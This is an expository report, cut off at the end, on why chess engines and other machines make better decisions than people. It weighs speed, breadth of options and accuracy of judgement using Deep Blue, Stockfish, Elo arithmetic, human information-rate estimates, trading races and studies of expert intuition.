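# Why machines out-decide people: speed, breadth of options, or accuracy of judgement

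## The parts of a decision and how superhuman performance is measured

Computer programs now make better decisions than the best people in chess, Go and many other games, and in some practical tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's chess programs, called engines, are far stronger. It is less clear why they win. An engine's advantage may come from speed, since it calculates far more per second than a person can. The engine may consider options that no person would think of, or it may simply judge each option better. A machine slowed to a human pace should lose most of its advantage if that advantage comes from speed, but keep it if it comes from better judgement.

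### Options, evaluation and the clock

A decision of this kind has two parts. Option generation produces candidate actions to compare. Evaluation estimates how good a candidate would be, or how good the situation it leads to would be. Both share a time limit, and when it runs out the decision maker has to act on the best estimate so far.

The division is old. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) find versions of it in both of the traditions that made chess a scientific subject. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked how players perceive a position, come up with candidate moves, analyse them and choose one. Claude Shannon, writing about a machine in 1950, split the problem into looking ahead and evaluating positions. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish nine stages: representing the board and rules correctly, assessing the situation, generating candidates,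 calculating ahead, making long-range plans, weighing alternatives, choosing, explaining the choice, and reflecting on one's own reasoning. Most of these fit into the coarser division with little loss. For example, calculating and weighing are both evaluation, and much of reflection is knowing when to stop.

In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) graded professional chess players' moves against an engine. In their example, the engine's best move for Black was knight to b4, which would have left White ahead by 0.95 pawns (one pawn unit is roughly the advantage of having an extra pawn). Black took on b2 with the queen instead, which left White ahead by 1.14, so the move was 0.19 pawns worse than the engine's choice.

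When a chess player makes a capture instead of a better knight move, the record of the game doesn't show why. The player may never have thought of the knight move, in which case comparing the other candidates more carefully could not have found it. Or the player may have thought of it but overrated the capture, or meant to check it but been short of time.

Thinking time is also hard to interpret. Strittmatter and colleagues compared the professionals' moves with those of an engine limited to roughly human strength. Players who were short of time departed from that benchmark more often and did worse. Quick moves also departed from it more often, but they tended to be better. Strittmatter and colleagues suspect that intuition and experience explain this, because a player who sees a good move plays it, while one who doesn't keeps thinking. If so, a long think is partly a sign that the player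 is having trouble, and the time spent on a move doesn't directly show how much extra time helps.

### How an engine handles the same position

When choosing a move, a traditional engine searches through possible future sequences of moves. It considers Black's possible moves, then White's replies to each, then Black's replies to those, down to a fixed depth. These sequences form a branching structure called the game tree, and each position the engine examines is a node. At the end of each line, the engine applies an evaluation function. In the version that Strittmatter and colleagues used, this was a formula written by people that scored the pieces left on the board, king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure.

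The engine then works backwards. Suppose that White has two good replies to the queen's capture on b2, one worth 0.60 pawns to White and the other 1.14. White will choose the second, so the capture is worth 1.14 to White. Repeating this step from the ends of the tree to its root gives a value to each move that Black could play now. Engines save a great deal of work by skipping any branch that they have already shown to be irrelevant to the final choice. Even so, Stockfish 8, the engine in the study, needed 3.87 seconds to search this position to a depth of 21 moves. It examined roughly 10 to 100 million nodes per second on an ordinary computer, so it searched between 39 and 387 million nodes for one move.

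Newer systems use neural networks, programs trained on many examples instead of given written rules, for parts of the decision. A policy network handles option generation by assigning each possible move in a position a probability of being the right one. It might give the knight move 40 per cent, the capture 30 per cent and most of the rest almost nothing, so a search guided by these probabilities wastes little effort on hopeless moves. A value network is a learned form of evaluation that takes in a position and outputs a single number, the expected result of the game from there.

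Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, sort strong chess systems by how they combine these pieces. Deep Blue and Stockfish are classical searchers. AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero learn by playing against themselves and use what they have learned to guide a search. A few networks choose a move directly from the board without searching. Recent versions of Stockfish blur these categories because they also use a neural network to evaluate positions, although their search is still largely classical.

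### Three advantages, and how one turns into another

Speed here means more computation per second, so that the same procedure can run more times before time runs out. An advantage in options means a set of candidates that is larger or more often contains the best action. A larger set doesn't necessarily contain the best action more often, and even a list of every legal move, which always contains the best one, is of little use to someone who can't judge which move is best. An advantage in accuracy of judgement means less error per evaluation, where the error is the difference between the player's or program's estimate and the true value.

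Speed, breadth of options and accuracy of judgement can in principle be tested separately. We can test speed by giving the player with the black pieces another ten minutes and changing nothing else. We can test breadth by asking whether the player has looked at knight to b4, without hinting whether the move is good. We can test accuracy by leaving the player's candidate moves alone and correcting the estimate of the position after the capture. If merely mentioning the knight move changes the decision, the player was missing an option.

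In practice, each advantage can be converted into the others, and speed is the easiest to convert. An engine that becomes ten times faster can consider more candidate moves, or it can stay with the knight move and the queen's capture and follow both further ahead, which makes its estimate of each more reliable. Computation limited breadth for Strittmatter and colleagues, who had the engine compute values for only the six best moves in each position because going beyond six required too much of it.

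Their figures also show how much a deeper search can improve play. Stockfish 8 played at about 2700 on the Elo rating scale, roughly the strength of a strong grandmaster, when it searched to a depth of 12 moves, and at about 3150 when it searched to a depth of 21. The evaluation function was the same throughout, so the gain of some 450 points came from computation alone. It can be described as a gain in either speed or accuracy. The formula applied at the end of each line was just as crude, but the estimates at the root of the tree, where the engine chooses its move, were much better. To avoid always counting speed as accuracy, this report uses "accuracy" to mean the accuracy of a single evaluation before any search has improved it.

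Better judgement can also reduce the computation needed. A good policy network lets the search ignore most moves, and a more accurate evaluation makes a shallow search good enough. The value of an extra option also depends on how accurately the decision maker can evaluate it, and there is a formula for this relation.

### Ratings

The usual measure of playing strength is Elo, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the expected score of player A against player B is

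E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Dionisopoulos and colleagues give the ratings of two leading engines on 19 April 2026, from a list on which each engine has 15 minutes for 40 moves: 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. The difference is 208 points, and 208 divided by 400 is 0.52. Ten to the power of −0.52 is about 0.30, so Stockfish's expected score is 1 / 1.30, or 0.77. Over a hundred games that would be 77 points, for example from 54 wins and 46 draws.

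The volunteers who run those lists also publish actual scores, which allow a rough check of the formula. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), one weaker engine scored 9.3 per cent against opponents rated 392 points higher on average, where the formula gives 9.5. The fit is worse on another list, where Stockfish 18 scored 63.4 per cent against opponents rated 72 points lower on average and the formula gives 60.2. Averaging over many opponents makes the comparison less exact, and a rating point may not be the same size on every list.

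| Player | Rating | Pool | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3652 | engines, standard chess | April 2026 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 3444 | engines, standard chess | April 2026 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | engines, Fischer random chess (shuffled starting position) | September 2026 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3829 | engines, Chess324 (another shuffled variant) | September 2026 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2872 | people, standard chess | January 2020 |

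Carlsen was world champion at the time of that rating, but it can't be compared directly with Stockfish's 3652 because the two ratings come from separate pools. The formula would convert the 780-point difference into about one point for Carlsen in a hundred games, but that prediction would be valid only if both ratings were on the same scale. The formula uses only differences, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would change no prediction about games between those engines. The zero of each scale is therefore arbitrary, and only games between the two pools could align the scales. Such games hardly take place any more. The September 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE (2026), reflects events such as the Sinquefield Cup and the Cairns Cup, where people play people. The table's two entries for Stockfish 18 come from different pools and are 264 points apart.

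The size of a rating point can also differ between scales. The chess server Lichess tells its users that ratings compare players within one pool and do not carry over to other sites. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby project that runs rated engines on Lichess, estimates that a gap of about 182 points on its own engine scale shrinks to about 100 on Lichess, and it treats even that conversion as approximate. The best engines are still much stronger than the best people, but the two rating lists cannot show by how much.

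A rating also reflects the conditions under which a player competes. The engine lists use a fixed thinking time, adjusted to a standard processor, as Banks explains, while the professionals in the study had at least two hours each per game. An engine's rating combines any gains from speed, breadth of options and accuracy in a single number.

### Grading single moves, and judging by results

The 0.19 pawns that Black lost is an example of a finer measure, which is how much worse a move is than a strong engine's best move. It grades one decision at a time and can compare people and machines that have never played each other. Strittmatter and colleagues rated their restricted engine at 2700 by comparing its losses on this measure with those of human players whose ratings they knew. In about 60 per cent of positions, the person and the restricted engine did equally well by this measure.

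The measure depends on the engine's accuracy. Even the best engines cannot determine the optimal move in most positions, and grading with a stronger program than Stockfish 8 might change the 0.19 or reverse its sign. The engine also grades each move as if the opponent will find the best reply. Against a tired human, a move that is hard to answer may be the better practical choice even though it counts as a small mistake. The grade depends on the scale as well. Dionisopoulos and colleagues rank all legal moves and score the best 1 and the worst 0, so the second-best move always looks nearly perfect, even in positions where every move but one loses the game.

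Outside games there is usually no engine to supply the best action, which leaves only the outcome to judge by, such as whether the patient recovered or the borrower repaid the loan. People care about outcomes, but one outcome is weak evidence of how good a decision was, because luck also affects the result, whether the choice was sound or careless. The comparison therefore needs many cases. It also needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise, but a bank, for example, never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

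### A good move does not show how the player found it

All these measures assess the decision but not the process behind it. Ciancarini and Pareschi show that research has become lopsided as a result. They classified 84 lines of chess research published from 2023 to 2026, covering people, engines, neural networks and language models (networks trained to predict text). Of these, 63 dealt with the choice of a move and 40 with evaluation, but only 24 with calculation or search and 12 with the generation of candidates. Of the 28 that involved language models, 19 dealt with the choice of a move and four with candidate generation. The whole set was not independently coded a second time, so a few classifications could change, but the gap between 63 and 12 would remain.

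A chess engine can grade any move within seconds. Ciancarini and Pareschi think this convenience is partly why people treat the grade as an account of the reasoning behind the move. This does little harm with a classical engine, because anyone can read its program to see how it searches and evaluates. A trained network's code doesn't show how it chooses a move, and the network may play knight to b4 without comparing that move with any other. Claims about how a network decides therefore need other evidence, either from inside the network or from experiments that change one part of the process (the time, the candidates or the search) and hold the others constant.

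We can't safely rely on a machine's own explanation of how it made a decision. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to write out its reasoning and then give a chess move. They first trained one version on single best moves and another on sequences of best play, then put both through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The two versions chose moves about equally well, but the written reasoning matched the move played only in the version trained on sequences.

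## The case that machines win by being faster

Speed is the simplest of the possible advantages because it requires no new kind of thinking. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence could do what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

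### A human mind, only faster

Suppose a mind works exactly like a grandmaster's but runs 10,000 times faster. Each minute on the chess clock gives it 10,000 minutes of thought, or nearly a week. It would find only what the grandmaster could have found in that week, and it would misjudge the same positions. Experiments that slow machines down can help test whether real machines win only by being faster.

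A faster mind and a larger team both provide more computation per second, but they aren't interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Extra people help least when each step depends on the result of the one before. Ten players can study ten candidate moves at once, but they take about as long as one player to follow a single long line of play.

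Estimates of how fast a machine mind could run usually start from hardware. In the same summary, Bostrom says that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses switching speeds to estimate speed of thought. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is ten million times faster. If imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page offers this to illustrate what physics permits, and the thousand operations don't include the computation that determines whether a neuron fires.

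The comparison is between the speeds of single parts, and a brain has an enormous number of slow parts working at once. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17 operations per second for the whole brain. He also cited a much lower estimate of 10^14 by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If even Moravec's figure is about right, Kasparov's brain was doing some 65 times as much computing as the fastest computer in the year he lost to Deep Blue. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that the machine's advantage was not in total computation. Deep Blue used almost all of its computation to examine chess positions, while a human brain can use very little of its own for that purpose.

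### Human limits

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths argued in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that much of human thinking is a response to limits on time, computation and communication. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to compute with, and they can pass on what they know only through narrow channels such as speech. They therefore have to learn from few examples, break large problems into small ones, and teach each other. Machines face much looser limits because their owners can add processors, train them on more experience than a person could get in a lifetime, and copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

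Griffiths was explaining why human and machine intelligence may differ in kind, which is a broader claim than that machines win by speed. Some of his contrast concerns learning, which happens long before the decision. A program needs great speed to play millions of practice games, but in a real game the benefit may appear as better judgement. People who hold the speed view can attribute some of that judgement to speed, but their claim is then about how the machine became good, and it could be true of a machine that now decides slowly.

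*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure human slowness, estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a choice among eight equally likely actions carries three bits. Zheng and Meister count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task.

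Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

To check that fingers aren't the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister considered people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so taking one in requires 65 bits. In a record solve, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The whole solve took 12.78 seconds, so looking and turning took similar amounts of time. If the hands were much slower than perception, the turning should have taken far longer.

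| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a laboratory reaction test | about 5 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

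These figures, all from Zheng and Meister, span a factor of ten, so "about 10" is a very rough estimate. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* separately reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a mouse, near the bottom of that range. The limit also affects choices in reaction tests, where the time needed to choose rises in proportion to the information in the choice. *Artificial Stupidity* lists this relationship, known as Hick's law, among the limits on human processing. At 5 bits per second, choosing among eight equally likely responses takes about 0.4 seconds longer than choosing between two.

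### What the ten bits leave out

The estimate depends on which differences in behaviour count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of its sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, calculated that describing a person's posture by 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. This is plainly an overestimate, because it treats each group as moving independently of the others and of its own last position. Still, controlling the body clearly involves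 much more information than choosing what to do.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) interprets the 10 bits as the rate at which a person updates high-level choices, while the body and lower-level parts of the nervous system work out the details. Jiang treats it as still an empirical question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain without reaching behaviour.

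A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one carries at most about 5 bits. A player who takes three minutes to choose produces less than 0.03 bits per second, hundreds of times below the supposed limit of 10 bits per second. Deep Blue produced moves at about the same rate. The limit therefore can't explain why Kasparov lost, since neither side's output came near it and the measure leaves out the calculation between moves. In StarCraft, players issue commands continuously, so the limit affects play directly, and organisers have therefore made programs act at a human rate.

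Zheng and Meister also observe that the senses process about a billion bits per second in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to follow one line at a time. This observation applies better to chess, where even grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. A player who could follow many lines at once would have a powerful advantage, and a computer can. Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. Their measurements don't support so broad a prediction, because they show that people are slow but not how much going faster would help with a given task.

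### Deep Blue

Deep Blue is the classic example of a machine that won by calculating faster. Three of its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine divided its search among 480 purpose-built chess chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In the 1997 match the system averaged about 126 million positions per second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A three-minute search reached an average depth of about 12 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and went much deeper along forcing lines.

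A rough formula shows what the speed bought. If each position leads to b new ones worth examining, a search to depth d covers about b^d positions, so a machine that can examine N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

With 35 legal moves per position and ideal pruning of irrelevant branches, the branching factor b falls to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6. For 23 billion positions the formula gives a depth of 13, close to what Deep Blue achieved. A person searching the same way at one position per second would cover 180 positions in three minutes and reach a depth of about 3. Making the machine ten times faster adds only about 1.3 moves of depth, so Deep Blue needed an enormous advantage in speed to see ten moves further than this imaginary player. Real grandmasters examine only a few promising lines and often see much further than three moves.

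Deep Blue also relied on an evaluation function, which people wrote with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, to score positions on some 8,000 features. The designers built it into the chips, so a detailed evaluation took very little time. An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996. For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, and it also raised the number of features from about 6,400, partly to fix weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Deep Blue then won by 3.5 to 2.5. Because the team made both changes at once, and the margin was one point over six games, the result isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from speed.

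Stockfish 8, a later engine than Deep Blue, needed to examine at most 387 million positions to choose a move. Strittmatter and colleagues rated it at about 3150. Deep Blue examined at least 59 times as many positions and only narrowly beat a man rated around 2800. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, and different programs may count positions differently. But speed doesn't easily explain the gap in strength, because the stronger program searched far less. Its programmers had found better ways to choose which lines to follow and to judge the resulting positions. AlphaZero later beat a version of Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

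Deep Blue's speed still mattered. At one position per second, it would not have challenged Kasparov, even with its 8,000 features. Its speed made a fairly crude style of play good enough to beat him, though a program with better judgement could have done so at a lower speed.

### Markets where being first is the prize

In some financial markets, traders can win by speed alone. When news moves the price of a share, offers to trade at the old price stay on the exchange for a moment. Fast traders race to accept these offers, while the traders who made them race to cancel. Everyone involved knows the right action, so the money goes to whoever's message reaches the exchange first.

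Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data include only successful trades and cancellations, so the researchers obtained the full record of messages to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, which also includes attempts that failed because someone else was faster. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes around a fifth of a second to react to a signal, enough time for at least 20,000 such races in a row.

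The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and the researchers estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and losses.

This is the clearest case for the speed view, because even a person who knew exactly what to do would lose every time. Speed decides the outcome here because the decision is easy and the whole prize goes to whoever is first, which is unusual. In most decisions, extra speed is valuable only if the decision maker can use the time saved to choose better. A chess player gains nothing by moving before the opponent is ready, and a doctor who reaches a diagnosis a millisecond sooner has not helped the patient.

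### How fast language models work

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a powerful future AI could take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In 2025, services offering the leading models typically delivered about 50 to 200 tokens per second, and some smaller models on specialised chips exceeded 1,000. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, about 37 times as fast as Zheng and Meister's typist. Counting one bit per character, as they do, gives around 375 bits per second.

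These figures measure writing speed, and a decision may take a lot of writing. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 per second take 100 seconds. A person who recognises the problem may answer sooner. But the 37-fold figure compares the model with someone copying a text, which is much faster than composing one. The model's advantage could be far larger for a report that takes a person a day to think through and write, provided the model's report is as good.

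METR's time horizon, another popular measure, tracks the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete, though people sometimes mistake it for a measure of speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such people two hours, but the model itself may need five minutes or five hours. When the horizon doubles, models can complete longer and usually harder tasks, but they may run at the same speed as before, or more slowly.

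### Steps that wait on the outside world

The main objection to the speed view is that thinking is often only part of the work. Cells grow at their own pace, patients take months to recover, and committees meet on fixed schedules. Amodei makes this point himself. He expects AI to speed up progress in biology about tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, even though he imagines millions of copies of these systems, each running 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

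Computer engineers have a formula for this effect, Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't be hurried, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A chemist whose experiments each require six hours of planning and analysis and four hours of waiting for a reaction spends 60% of each cycle thinking, so p is 0.6. A machine that thinks ten times faster cuts the thinking to 36 minutes, so a cycle takes 4.6 hours instead of ten and the work goes 2.2 times faster. That first tenfold increase brings nearly all the benefit, since a machine that thinks 100 times faster still needs 4.06 hours per cycle, a gain of about 2.5 times. Even infinitely fast thought would only make the work 2.5 times faster, because the four hours of waiting remain.

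A defender of speed can answer that a fast thinker need not run the same experiments. Suppose the chemist needs 20 experiments in sequence, which take 200 hours in all. The machine that thinks 100 times faster would finish the same series in about 81 hours. If it did ten times as much thinking before each experiment, each cycle would take 4.6 hours. If the extra thought also halved the number of experiments needed, the project would take 46 hours. That is 4.3 times faster than the chemist, above the apparent limit of 2.5.

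That answer holds only if extra thought leads to better experiments, and it may not. Sotala describes an argument that the returns diminish quickly because, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend, partly because small errors in the initial data grow, and a faster computer can't supply data that nobody collected. Sotala replies that the existence of such limits doesn't show that people are near them. The chemist's machine gets past the limit of 2.5 only if its extra hours of thought produce an experiment that the chemist would have missed, or a better estimate of which experiment will work.

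## The case that machines win by considering more options

A chemist can miss a good experiment because nothing in her experience brings it to mind, and another week of thought may only produce variations on the ones she has already thought of. According to the second view of the machine advantage, this is the main human weakness, and machines win because they consider good actions that people never think of. The argument starts from a theory of how human experts come up with actions.

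### Where an expert's options come from

De Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that grandmasters mostly started from better moves than ordinary strong players did, and did not look much further ahead. He also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, and the strongest players placed nearly every piece correctly. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon extended this test by adding boards with randomly placed pieces. The master's lead almost vanished on those boards, so it could not have come from a better general memory.

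Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which the two researchers called chunks. A castled king behind its row of pawns might be one chunk, and it takes up no more room in a master's memory than a single piece does in a beginner's. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes later versions of the theory, in which chunks are also linked to plans and likely moves, so recognising a pattern brings a move to mind. The patterns seem to be quite specific, because players remember positions less well when they see them in mirror image.

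If this is right, experts come up with options largely by remembering them. A move that was best in many positions the player has studied comes to mind quickly, while one that was best in only a few comes slowly or not at all. A program that has played millions of practice games could hold many more patterns than a person, including rare ones.

### The kitchen fire

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who must decide quickly, such as firefighters, and proposed the recognition-primed decision model. Sotala retells one of Klein's cases, in which a lieutenant and his crew entered a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire.

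The model begins with recognition. The lieutenant saw what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire and, recognising it, he knew what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and how crews usually respond. He didn't list alternatives. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which was the usual response.

The next step is to compare events with expectations. The water had little effect. The room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant couldn't explain this, but it felt wrong, so he ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a basement he hadn't known about, where the main fire was burning. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

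When recognition isn't enough, the expert runs a mental simulation. With more time, the lieutenant might have worked out that a fire below the floor would account for both the heat and the quiet. Experts can also use simulation to test an action before taking it. A firefighter planning to lift someone out of an awkward spot can imagine attaching the harness in one place, realise that it would injure the person, and try another. In Klein's model, the expert examines actions one at a time and takes the first that seems to work.

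This procedure is fast, and in an emergency a workable action is often enough. But an expert who stops at the first workable action never learns whether a later option would have been better. The lieutenant's story is also a single case told afterwards, so it can't show how often such hunches are wrong. Sotala notes that Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more sceptical of experts, came to agree that intuition is trustworthy only where the cues are stable and feedback is quick.

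### More patterns and larger simulations

In a 2017 article, Sotala uses Klein's model to divide human expertise into two parts, a store of patterns and the ability to use them in simulations. He argues that machines could exceed people in both.

Sotala points to programs that find patterns no expert would have looked for. One analysis of Facebook data found that men who "liked" a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. Other programs used people's likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. He infers that machines may eventually find usable patterns in fields where people see only noise, much as modern theory turned weather forecasting from guesswork into a skill.

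People can simulate only a few factors in their heads, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Klein estimated that mental simulations hold about three causal factors and pass through about six transitions from one state to the next, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10, starting in about six months, as the government closed unproductive plants. His forecast was fairly accurate overall, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed fewer plants. He could add the government's caution to the next simulation as a fourth factor, but that would already be more than most people can handle.

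Sotala's other evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants, the superforecasters, outdid intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone who gave 65 per cent to the correct answer every time would score about 0.25, while someone who gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.37. The superforecasters' predictions 300 days ahead were also more accurate than other people's at 100 days.

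The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate how likely tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat were to find polonium, a radioactive poison. The obvious explanation for a positive result would be that Israel had poisoned him. Flack also considered that Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have done it, or that someone had contaminated the body after his death to incriminate Israel. Each additional possibility made a positive result more likely. Sotala suggests that a machine could investigate many such possibilities at the same time and combine the findings.

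The superforecaster results give only limited support to the breadth view. Flack's three routes were explanations he weighed to estimate a probability, which is evaluation. Sotala also thinks that superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other participants, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions. He finds this encouraging because a small increase in breadth might bring a large gain, but the superforecasters could equally have weighed the same factors better. Their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5 per cent, so at least some of their skill lay in fine judgement.

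A larger simulation likewise improves the estimate of an action the expert already has in mind, while the larger store of patterns could supply new actions. Sotala warns that extra computer memory may not directly make larger simulations possible, because human working memory may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant.

### A familiar move hides a better one

If experts retrieve actions from memory, a familiar action might keep them from considering a better one. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. The next two also had a shorter solution, but over 80 per cent of people kept using the long one. When a puzzle then required the shorter method, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had skipped the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung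 effect.

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in experts. They showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn early, in which the attacker sacrifices the queen to trap the king behind its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time and knew to look for the shortest win.

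All six grandmasters found the shorter mate. Three of the six international masters did, and two of the 11 masters, but none of the 11 candidate masters. The researchers then moved one bishop so that smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the shorter mate now found it, so they had already had the knowledge they needed.

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the version without smothered mate to 24 weaker players, in rating classes A, B and C. In a second experiment, 36 other experts had up to five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. The lower half of the table shows the results for the four harder positions.

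| Experts, with the familiar solution on the board | Found the better one | Weaker players, with the familiar solution removed | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |
| International masters and grandmasters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate masters | 35% | Class C | 47% |

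The players on the right were about 600 rating points, or three standard deviations, weaker than the experts beside them. By the Elo formula, they would score about three points in a hundred games against those experts. Yet one familiar idea was enough to make the two groups perform equally well. This is a rough measure, since no group had more than 12 players and a tie at zero is weak evidence. Other experts did not expect this result. Twelve of them, shown the first position and both solutions, guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

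More time would probably not have helped these players. In the first experiment, those who missed the shorter mate looked for it for about eight or nine seconds before giving up, about as long as the others took to find it, and nobody was hurrying them. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) explain why. They tracked players' eyes and found that the first idea kept drawing a player's attention to the parts of the board that mattered for it, even while he believed he was looking for alternatives, so a faster thinker with the same habit would go over the same squares more often.

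The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the first idea is good enough to keep. Skill also offers protection, as the grandmasters did well in both experiments. The effect therefore probably explains more of the gap between a club player and an engine than of the gap between a world champion and an engine, though champions might also miss better moves in harder positions.

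A classical engine can't miss the better move in this way, because it starts from a list of all the legal moves. A search that relies on a policy network could, if the network gave that move too low a probability for the search to spend time on it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

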